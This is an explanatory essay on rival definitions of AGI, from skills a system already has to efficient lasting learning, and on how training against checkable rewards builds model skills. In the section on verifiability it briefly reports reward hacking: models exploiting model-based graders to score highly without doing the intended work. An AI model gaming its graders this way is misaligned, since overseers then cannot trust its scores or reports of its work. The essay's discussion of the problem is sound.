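# What Counts as AGI: Skill Cloning on Verifiable Tasks, or Data-Efficient Continual Learning and Agency

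## What the dispute is about and how language models learn

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI with the breadth of human ability, rather than a program that does one thing well, such as filtering spam or playing chess. The term came into common use in the early 2000s, and researchers have never agreed on what a system must do to qualify. One side of the present dispute would count a system as AGI if it performed at expert level on tasks whose results can be checked automatically, such as writing proofs and computer programs. This side expects other abilities to follow from the same kind of training. The other side requires a system that learns new work from little experience, keeps what it learns and pursues goals on its own.

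The argument intensified in September 2026, when two executives said that AGI had arrived. On 3 September OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released the model GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters on a call, "For me personally, I do think we're there." According to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he did not declare AGI on OpenAI's behalf and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

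Neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the AGI Society, an association that promotes AGI research. This is plainly right for Huang. His full post, which appears in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, contains a chip count, a four-year timeline from ChatGPT to Astra, congratulations, and a promise of 400,000 more chips. He had offered definitions before. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). Fox Business attributes a different test to him and to Nvidia, which is top-tier scores on professional certifications and standardised exams. A system could pass all those exams without being able to create such a company, so it matters which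 test he had in mind.

Brockman's case is less clear. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) says he was using OpenAI's own definition, systems generally smarter than humans. But in The Next Web's launch-day article, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), the reporter gives that definition, and Brockman is quoted as leaving the matter "up to the reader to decide". The AGI Society's reading fits the quotations better, though it links to the wrong source for his "we're there", which he said on the media call. The link goes to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he made the looser claim that "in some ways" the AGI era had begun, and that the previous model, Astra or the next one would probably cross most people's threshold.

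Huang also had a commercial interest in the answer, since Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and sells it chips. That is a reason to ask for his evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false. The claim is hard to test without a definition.

### Skills a system has, and skills it can acquire

One standard for AGI is based on the work a system can do now, regardless of how it acquired its skills. OpenAI's charter is close to this standard because it refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", although it also requires them to be highly autonomous. A developer may install the skills one at a time before release by having the model imitate experts and then practise against an automatic marker, a process that can be called "skill cloning". Anyone can apply the standard by choosing tasks, running the system and counting its successes. But no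 list of tasks covers everything people do, so the standard's supporters rely on a prediction that a model with enough checkable skills will also have the uncheckable ones.

The rival standard, which is older, concerns what a system can learn to do and how much experience it needs. Peter Voss, one of the researchers who promoted the term AGI in its early years, told Fortune (2025) that they defined it as a system that could learn to do reliably any mental work a competent person could. Supporters of this standard disagree about how fast the system must learn. IEEE's overview *Artificial general intelligence* treats efficient acquisition of new skills as the mark of generality but lists learning at human speed among the contested requirements. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, is more demanding. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a truly intelligent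 system would have read far less than a person and would learn much better. Ability to learn is also harder to measure than skill, because the examiner has to find a task that is new to a system trained on text from much of the internet.

Two hypothetical systems illustrate the difference. The first, the frozen expert, has every checkable skill at expert level but learns nothing lasting. It can prove theorems, repair programs and reconcile a company's accounts as well as any specialist. But it might work in an office where one client's invoices need a second signature, for reasons that no manual records. It would follow the rule on the day a colleague mentioned it, then need to be told again the following week.

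The other system, the fast novice, has few skills but learns any job as quickly as a capable person would. At first it cannot write a working program or read a balance sheet. After a few years of training and practice it does both well, and it still remembers the rule about the invoices.

Someone who judges AGI by the skills a system already has would call the frozen expert AGI, or close to it, and the fast novice a promising beginner. Someone who judges it by the ability to acquire skills would reverse those verdicts. Neither system exists, and real ones have some of each quality, but a person's verdict on these two cases usually shows which standard they hold.

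Under the wording of OpenAI's charter, the frozen expert may also fail if most economically valuable work involves learning things on the job that nobody could have taught in advance. A defender of the skills standard can answer that a system that starts with enough skills has little left to learn. Who is right depends on what jobs involve, so choosing a definition of AGI won't settle the disagreement.

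### How a language model learns

Whether existing systems resemble the frozen expert depends on when they learn. A language model is a program that takes some text and computes a probability for each word or part of a word that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers that start out roughly random.

Training sets the model's weights, and its longest stage is usually pretraining. The developer gives the model an enormous body of text and has it predict each piece from the ones before it. If the model gave probability *p* to the piece that actually came next, its error is −log *p*. With natural logarithms, the error is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred, so confident mistakes produce the largest errors. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced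 the error, and repeats the process on more text.

Language models pick up grammar and geography through training, without anyone entering them by hand. A model whose weights encode the capital of Australia will predict some sentences better than one whose weights do not, and such knowledge accumulates over many small corrections. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued to Musser that next-word prediction is unlike other narrow tasks because doing it well requires knowledge of the world. Training is done on a very large scale. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, that Astra was its first model pretrained on more than 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that do the arithmetic.

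After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or complete tasks, so developers train it further. In one method, people or other models write good responses, and the same error-reducing procedure adjusts the weights to make similar responses more likely. In another, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer can be a person, a second model, or a program that checks the result. When it is a program, the method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is the main source of the checkable skills at issue here.

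After the developer releases the model, its weights normally stay fixed and are the same for every user. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction can change the model's next reply, but it doesn't change the weights. The company may collect conversations and later train on them in bulk, which produces a new version of the model.

The correction can change the next reply because of the context window, which is the text and other input that a model can take into account at one time. The window holds the user's messages, any documents supplied, the results of tools such as a web search, and the model's own earlier output. The model generates each new word from its weights and the contents of the window. A model shown three examples of an invented notation can often use it correctly for the rest of the session, which researchers call in-context learning. But the window has a maximum size.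 A new session also starts with the same weights and none of the old conversation in the window, so the model retains nothing of the rule about the invoices.

The software around a model, known as a harness, can bring it back by saving notes to a file during one session and loading them into the window at the start of the next. In the Stratechery interview, the interviewer connected AGI with ongoing learning and asked whether written notes were the end state or whether AGI had to wait for a model that learns continuously. Brockman replied that the choice between storing memories in the weights and storing them on a written scratchpad was among the "details". He cared about whether the system can learn from its user and adapt. He therefore accepts learning as part of the test and rejects only the demand for a particular mechanism, which puts him closer to the other side than his remarks at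 the launch suggest.

A fair objection to him is that a note can carry only what someone has put into words, and it helps only if the harness loads it at the right moment. The rule about the invoices fits in a sentence, but an experienced editor's sense of when a paragraph has gone wrong probably doesn't, and people acquire that sense through practice. Brockman himself described written guidance going out of date. During 2026, OpenAI staff painstakingly wrote instructions to show its models how the company does things, and he said a number of these now make Astra perform worse. He took this as a sign that Astra generalises better than the instructions allowed for. It also means that someone has to revise a system's written knowledge when the underlying model changes.

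### Three separate questions

People who argue about AGI are often answering different questions: what the word should mean, what present systems can do, and when more capable systems will come.

People choose what "AGI" means, and no experiment will settle it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The differences between those ideas hardly mattered while every existing system was far from all of them, but now the choice of definition can change the date of AGI's arrival by years. In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig wrote that AGI had already arrived, because the language models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Bach would not call even the much stronger systems of 2026 AGI. The two sides could disagree in this way even if they agreed on every fact about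 what those models do.

Evidence can show what present systems can do, but it has to be about the system in question. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, he told Roytburg, but he had to supervise it for three hours, so recording only the success would have been misleading. Results also depend on the harness, the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test set in unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness. The AGI Society points out that a stronger internal model produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and that Astra formalised and verified the result. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026), OpenAI published no score for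 the launch on GDPval, its own benchmark of economically valuable work. That score would have been directly relevant to the charter's wording.

Halperin looks to the bond market for a forecast of when more capable AI systems will come. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save today, so borrowers must offer them higher interest rates. He estimates, as a rule of thumb, that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about a point to real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Real rates have risen three to four points since 2021, and he attributes some of the rise to spending on AI infrastructure. But the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US Treasury yields fell, on average, by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. For the next five years, Halperin forecasts a dot-com boom "twice as fast and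 twice as hard".

All of this concerns growth, but growth doesn't reliably show which standard a system meets. Many copies of the frozen expert could greatly raise output without ever learning anything lasting. The fast novice might satisfy Voss's definition on its first day but contribute very little until it finished training.

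## What published definitions of AGI require

Voss's definition was informal, and companies and researchers have since published more exact ones. Some are based on the work a system can do, and others on how efficiently it learns or how it performs on a list of human mental abilities. The frozen expert and the fast novice fare differently under each, and in several cases the wording doesn't settle whether they qualify.

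### Definitions based on work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The company now puts less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), and the principles its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 are more about the present. But researchers who propose their own definitions still compare them with the charter's.

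"Humans" in that sentence could mean average workers or the best ones. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages, and the plural "systems" might allow a different specialist for each job. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, raises two further problems. Artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear economic value, although people associate them with intelligence. And a system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it, but the law may prevent deployment however capable the system is.

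Whether the frozen expert counts as AGI depends most on whether "work" means tasks or whole jobs. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gives a working definition of AGI based on whole jobs, as a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. According to CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI definition*, he has also given a broader standard of doing about 98% of all jobs at least as well, as fast and as cheaply as a person. He finds the knowledge-work definition more useful for near-term debates because robotics is progressing more slowly.

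The word "completely" makes this test hard to pass. If every job consisted of 100 tasks and the frozen expert could do 95 of them, it could do 95% of the work without completely automating any job.

Patel argues that no predefined set of skills can automate even a single job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist doubted that AI would soon do her work. Part of it was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem that a model could easily learn. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that another small task will follow this one. Building a separate training programme for each would not be worthwhile, he says, whereas a human employee learns them all on the job.

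A system that cannot learn something on the spot and keep it fails Patel's test if more than 5% of knowledge-work jobs require this. The test doesn't depend on every job requiring it, a claim for which a dinner conversation is weak evidence, and some routine jobs may involve little such learning. Patel also considers the reply that building a skill into a model once is more efficient than having every copy learn it. He accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

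Patel admits that he has changed his definition of AGI. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It could not, and he decided that his old definition had been too narrow. He expects to reach the same conclusion about his current definition around 2030. The 95% figure is at least a fixed answer to critics who might fairly ask what would satisfy him. He mostly revises his estimate of which abilities a system would need to reach it.

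### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with a scale. On each task, they compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. An Emerging AGI is about as good as or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A Competent AGI matches at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and the thresholds for Expert and Exceptional AGI are the 90th and 99th percentiles. Artificial superintelligence outperforms everyone. With this scale, some disputes about whether AGI has arrived become disputes about which level should be called AGI. For example, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 claim concerned Emerging AGI, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional AGI.

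Skilled adults are a demanding comparison group because the system is measured against translators at translation and tax lawyers at tax law, and no single person reaches the median in most professions. How much this matters depends on the list of tasks, which Morris and colleagues left for others to draw up. If the list includes many specialisms, the fast novice would have to train for much longer than one human career to become a Competent AGI. On its first day it would be an Emerging AGI at most. Morris and colleagues want to judge a system by its potential, but they mean work that it can already do and that nobody has yet given it, so the fast novice gets no credit for what it could learn.

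The frozen expert's level is harder to determine. It may well have the skills of an Expert AGI, but Morris and colleagues describe the ability to learn new tasks as a key prerequisite for generality, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use. They leave open whether a system must pass tests of learning to reach a given level, and their definition doesn't require it to keep what it learns. The frozen expert can follow a new rule for the rest of the day, which may be enough to meet this prerequisite.

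Morris and colleagues also think Competent AGI probably best matches several earlier definitions, including those of the AI researchers Shane Legg and Murray Shanahan. Legg described a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, and Shanahan described an AI that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can. The fast novice meets Shanahan's definition on its first day but probably has to train before it meets Legg's, so assigning both definitions to the same level obscures the point in dispute.

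Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, considers simple performance definitions too loose because outperforming people on a set of tasks shows only as much generality as the set contains, and the person who claims AGI usually chooses the tasks. This objection applies to Huang's professional exams. Aguilera Briones also examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a simple performance definition, and not under the Levels scale or definitions based on psychological tests or efficient learning. Economic definitions gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

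One person did all of this scoring, and the loose definition is a composite rather than any company's published wording. Aguilera Briones also marks down OpenAI's charter for not stating its position on autonomy, although the charter's definition begins with "highly autonomous". The objection about who chooses the tasks is still a good one. Defenders of performance definitions reply that if a system does expert work across a wide range of paid jobs, asking for more looks like "metaphysics obstructing an obvious practical fact". Aguilera Briones takes this reply seriously. It is persuasive as long as the range is wide and someone other than the developer chose it.

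### Chollet's measure of efficient learning

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after allowing for its initial knowledge, the amount of experience it had and how far the test differed from the training. Chollet argues against measuring intelligence by skill because a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, and the resulting system may be useless at anything else.

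Chollet separates the learner from what it produces. During training, an "intelligent system" works through examples of a task, receives feedback and writes a "skill program" for it. The tester then runs the skill program on new situations without the learner. In these terms, the algorithm that trains a neural network is part of the intelligent system, and the trained network is a skill program. The frozen expert is therefore something like a very large skill program, and intelligence should be attributed mostly to the process that trained it.

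In simplified form, the measure is:

intelligence = average over tasks of (*S* × *G*) ÷ (*P* + *E*)

*S* is the skill the system reaches. The other quantities refer to the shortest computer program that does the task well enough. *P*, for priors, is the share of that program's information that the system had before training. *E*, for experience, is the relevant new information it received during training, measured on the same scale. The full formula also gives each task a value and averages over the courses of training a system might go through.

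*G* is the generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the good program that is not already supplied by the system's starting state and the simplest program that handles all the training examples. (Chollet's prose describes *G* as the share that these two explain, but his formula gives the remainder.) He illustrates this with points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true, but it fails on a new point, −0.1, which is also labelled "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets the new point right.

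An example with invented numbers illustrates the formula. Three systems reach the same skill on a task. Two of them, a quick learner and a slow learner, start with the same knowledge, but the slow learner has to go through the same lessons repeatedly. Its experience adds up to more because each lesson is still new to it when repeated. The third system has the solution from the start.

| System | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
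|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.48 ÷ 0.4 = 1.2 |
| Slow learner | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.48 ÷ 1.2 = 0.4 |
| Solution built in | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 ÷ 1.0 = 0 |

An ordinary test would give all three systems the same score. By Chollet's measure, the quick learner is three times as intelligent as the slow one, and the third system shows no intelligence on this task.

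The frozen expert resembles the third system on everything it has mastered, and it could still earn credit on unfamiliar tasks by learning within a session. Chollet's formula measures data efficiency but not retention, because in his basic set-up the learner starts afresh on each task. He notes that one could extend the set-up to lifelong learning. People who reject the frozen expert usually want both data efficiency and retention.

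The fast novice does well because it can become skilled at any human job with little knowledge and ordinary amounts of practice. Chollet treats generality as a matter of degree and sets no threshold for AGI. In his view, human-like AI would cover the same range of tasks as people and generalise over them equally well. He also thinks that efficiency comparisons make sense only between systems that reach the same level of skill, so reaching a mediocre level quickly wouldn't count.

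Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a task. Chollet's substitute is ARC, a collection of grid puzzles. His formula applies to whatever range of tasks a tester chooses, but ARC tests only one kind of puzzle. His rules for a fair test also exclude almost every paid job, because tasks may not use language and may assume only what he thinks people know from birth, such as basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and space. Someone could build a broader test, and Chollet never presents his definition as the only valid one.

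One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning is all there is to intelligence, but accepts that it is one manifestation of intelligence. Patel seems to hold a similar view, since he judges AGI by jobs but gives sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence in *The data black hole at the center of AI*.

### Ability profiles

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from about a century of results on mental tests. Each of the ten abilities contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025:

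| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

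Both models are old, so their totals don't describe the systems of late 2026. The zeros for storage are the most relevant scores. In one storage test, the model must format a balance sheet according to a standard that came up earlier in the week. In another, it must apply a user's rules and corrections over time without a reminder, which is almost exactly the problem of the invoices and the second signature.

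The frozen expert would get nothing for storage and could never earn those 10 points, so its highest possible total is 90%. The fast novice might start with no marks for knowledge, literacy or mathematics, which would limit it to 70% at first, but it could earn the other 30 points by studying.

Because only 100% counts as AGI, the average hides a missing required ability only when people read the total as a measure of how close a system is to AGI. The frozen expert totals 90% because it has nine complete abilities and lacks the tenth. A slightly weak all-rounder, with nine tenths of the marks for every ability, also totals 90%. If the score were the lowest ability instead of the average, the all-rounder would get 90% and the frozen expert 0%. Hendrycks and colleagues give the same example of a system with 90% and no long-term storage. They say that a form of "amnesia" would severely limit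 it, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) avoids the problem by setting a threshold for every family of abilities and scoring a system in each family by its worst result. A strong result in one family then cannot make up for a failure in another. But this is an improvement only if each family is necessary. A defender of the frozen expert could point out that people with severe amnesia often keep their reasoning and vocabulary. Many of them cannot hold a job, yet few people would say they lack general intelligence.

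*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another paper from Google DeepMind, lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition combine several of these. For each faculty, the system and a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school take tests that the system's developers have not seen. The system's score is the percentage of the sample it outperforms, and the paper does not combine the scores into a total. A system that lags behind people in even one faculty does not match human generality.

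They name six kinds of learning that an AGI should be capable of:

- forming concepts from particular cases
- associating things that occur together
- learning from rewards and punishments
- learning by watching others
- acquiring a skill through practice
- learning languages, including programming languages and ways of using tools

The frozen expert might manage all six within a session. Burnell and colleagues count the loss of something already learned as a failure of memory, so the expert's trouble with the invoices would fall under memory. They add in a footnote that systems should be able to learn and retain new knowledge and skills over time.

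The two groups treat written notes differently. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and judge what it accomplishes rather than how. A harness that saved the rule about the invoices and loaded it the following week could therefore let the frozen expert pass, at least on rules that fit into a sentence. They concede that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying ability. They call using a long context window in place of long-term memory a "contortion" that is expensive and fails on work that needs weeks of accumulated context. Tests may eventually show how much notes can do, but Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the existing tests of learning.

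### How the two test cases fare

These verdicts are for the frozen expert without a harness that keeps notes, and for the fast novice on its first day.

| Definition | Frozen expert | Fast novice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Yes if "work" means tasks and it is autonomous enough; doubtful if "work" means whole jobs | No |
| Competent AGI, from Morris and colleagues | Unclear: it can learn new tasks but not retain them | No, Emerging AGI at most |
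| Patel's 95% of knowledge-work jobs | No, if more than 5% of those jobs require lasting learning | No |
| Chollet's measure | Almost no credit for existing skills; some for learning within a session | High score, though there is no pass mark |
| AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues | No, 90% at most | No, perhaps 70% at most |
| Cognitive profile of Burnell and colleagues | No, because of memory | Probably not, because it knows too little |

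The fast novice fails mostly because it lacks training, so its results under these definitions would change as it learned. The frozen expert's results would stay the same until a developer retrained it or added something to the harness. A performance-based definition may therefore favour the frozen expert today and the fast novice in ten years.

### Whether human intelligence is general

All the definitions in the table use people as their standard. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that this rests on a confusion. In their view, evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and people feel general only because they cannot see what they are unable to do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history. He is good at chess only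 compared with other people, since ordinary computer programs play far better.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this argument rests on confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

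Goldfeder and colleagues are right about the limits of real people, but the same argument applies to every finite machine. It rules out generality over all possible problems and leaves open whether "general" can describe a wide but limited range. Chollet acknowledged the human limits in 2019. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one. He compared intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for life on the savanna and would be useless on Venus, but they can also swim across lakes and climb Everest. He therefore called human intelligence general in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call that a contradiction in terms, which seems too strict, since a hospital can be called general even if it treats only people.

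A definition can drop the human standard altogether. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) follows a definition by Legg and Marcus Hutter and treats progress as a rise in an agent's expected performance over all computable tasks, or some other very broad set. Goldfeder and colleagues object that no system with finite resources could be strong at all of these tasks, but a scale can rank systems even if none of them gets near the top. Chollet makes the more practical objection that people can currently define and assess only the tasks that matter to people.

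Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outperform people at any important human task and can also do useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. The frozen expert fails because it cannot adapt in any lasting way. The fast novice also fails, because it learns at a human pace and is not described as able to exceed human performance.

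They claim that speed of adaptation is a clear measure, whereas performance definitions require an endless list of tests. The advantage is smaller than this suggests, because a tester still has to choose the new tasks and decide how well the system must do them, and "important" is no easier to define than "economically valuable". The tester also has to know what the system has already learned, because a system that has practised something similar will adapt faster. Chollet's formula divides by priors for this reason.

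## How training on checkable outcomes gives a model skills

The frozen expert has every checkable skill by assumption, but real developers have to train each skill into a model. Their progress depends first on how well a program can distinguish good results from bad ones.

### Degrees of verifiability

Checks differ a good deal in what they establish. From the strictest to the loosest:

| Check | How it works | What it can miss |
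|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A program confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended, and whether anyone should care about it |
| Unit tests | The tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones | Faults on other inputs, and code that works but is hard to maintain |
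| Known answer | A program compares the final answer with a stored one | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, and right answers in an unexpected format |
| Human-written rubric | A person or a model gives marks for each item on a list | Anything the list leaves out, and work that only appears to meet it |
| No check | The developer has only examples to imitate | Any improvement on the examples |

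A proof checker establishes conclusively whether a proof is correct, but only for the statement it is given. If a mathematician forgets a condition when translating a theorem into the checker's language, the checker may accept a proof of a much easier statement. Unit tests are weaker because they cover only a sample of cases. For example, a sorting program that drops repeated values will pass every test in which the numbers are all different.

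Tasks graded by rubric barely fit the definition of a verifiable task. A second model can apply a rubric automatically, but its marks are judgments, and the model in training can learn what influences them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's account of training a reasoning model, reports that DeepSeek marked mathematics, code and logic by fixed rules because it had seen models exploit model-based graders during long training runs. It had no such rules for general helpfulness, so it trained a grader on 66,000 pairs of better and worse answers. It used preference graders of this kind only in the last 400 steps of training, because it found that longer use could lead to "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended work.

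### From expert examples to practice

Suppose a developer wants a model that can build financial forecasts in a spreadsheet. Patel notes that a supply chain of companies now builds practice environments for this and other skills.

Experts first build some forecasts and write down their reasoning, and the model learns to imitate them. The developer then sets up a practice environment, a sealed copy of the spreadsheet program with a task in it, such as forecasting a company's cash balance from three years of accounts. The model attempts the task many times, and its attempts differ because it picks each word partly at random. A verifier opens each finished spreadsheet and compares certain cells with the correct values. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the passing ones more likely, and the process repeats with another task.

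A model can learn some skills without expert examples. DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to practice. It made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in every training step, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. On AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are numbers, its single-attempt success rate rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each question several times and submitted the most common answer, it reached 86.7%, far above the average human competitor. During practice it also began to write longer solutions, check its own steps and go back to try other approaches, although DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and a set format.

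R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese partway through. DeepSeek therefore collected thousands of conversational examples to train the model it planned to release. An early version trained on them followed instructions better but scored only 59.0% on AIME, which DeepSeek attributed to the small number of examples. Practice against the verifier then raised the score to 74.0%. More broadly, DeepSeek argues that learning by imitating human examples limits how good a model can become.

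### The arithmetic of an update

After each group of attempts, the training program has to work out how strongly to encourage or discourage each one. DeepSeek used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares attempts at the same question with one another and gives each an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and passes twice, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each pass gets a score of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the two passing attempts and lowers the probability of the six failures, though less strongly for each. The rarer result always gets the score farther from zero, so one success among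 many failures has a large effect. The full method also limits how much a single update can change the model.

Every word in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a wrong turn in a passing solution gets +1.73 and a clever step in a failing one gets −0.58. These errors tend to cancel over many attempts, since wrong turns are more common in failures, but the need to average them out is one reason the training takes so many attempts.

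If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with pass-or-fail rewards the size of the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation, which is largest when half the attempts pass. The paper also calculates, from recorded success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, that 44% of groups of eight would contain only passes or only failures.

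A developer can throw such groups away or make more attempts at the hard problems. The second option takes a lot of compute. When a model solves a problem half the time, a group of 11 attempts gives on average 95% of the update that a very large group would give. Reaching 95% takes a group of 69 if the model solves the problem only 5% of the time.

### How much a pass or a failure reveals

Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, recalls his earlier argument that reinforcement learning gets much less information from each sample than imitation does. A result is informative only to the extent that it was uncertain beforehand. If a model passes with probability *p*, one pass-or-fail result carries at most

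H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. This quantity is the binary entropy of the pass rate.

| Pass rate | Most information per attempt | Chance that eight attempts all get the same mark |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.8% |
| 25% | 0.81 bits | 10% |
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 66% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 99% |

With imitation, a poor model gets more information from each example than a good model does. If a model gave the right answer a probability of 0.1%, seeing that answer supplies about 10 bits, nearly 900 times as much as it would get on average from making an attempt and learning whether it was right.

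Attempts are also long. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a model gets about 3 bits from each token (a word or part of a word) for most of pretraining. An early reasoning model might write more than 10,000 tokens before it got its single bit, and an agent on a longer task might write a million. Ord warns that these bit counts are upper limits on what a model could learn and that some bits are more useful than others.

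These figures make it puzzling that the training works as well as it does. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, Millidge (2026) says he initially agreed with Ord's reasoning, but he points out that a few hundred or thousand steps of reinforcement learning often take a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly. He argues that this happens because a pass or a failure is entirely about the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is unrelated to it. As evidence, he says that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation gives it something to learn from every word.

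Millidge calls all this speculative, and the comparison is imperfect because a model that imitates only its successes learns nothing from its failures. Still, Patel now partly agrees. He suggests that learning little per attempt may be good, since a small, well-targeted update disturbs less of what the model already knows.

The two also agree that practice can't do much until a model passes some of the time. A model with a pass rate of 0.1% rarely produces a success to learn from. Developers therefore raise the rate first through "mid-training", in which the model predicts text that resembles the target work.

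This dependence on earlier training has led some researchers to think that RLVR only draws out abilities a model already has. *ScaleBox* (2026), a paper on checking code, says this is still debated but cites recent experiments in which RLVR produced new strategies, beyond what a model could learn by imitating another model. The distinction may matter less than it seems, because a model that can already do each step of a task may still almost never finish the whole task. If a proof takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will finish about one proof in a thousand. If practice raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will finish about 60% of them.

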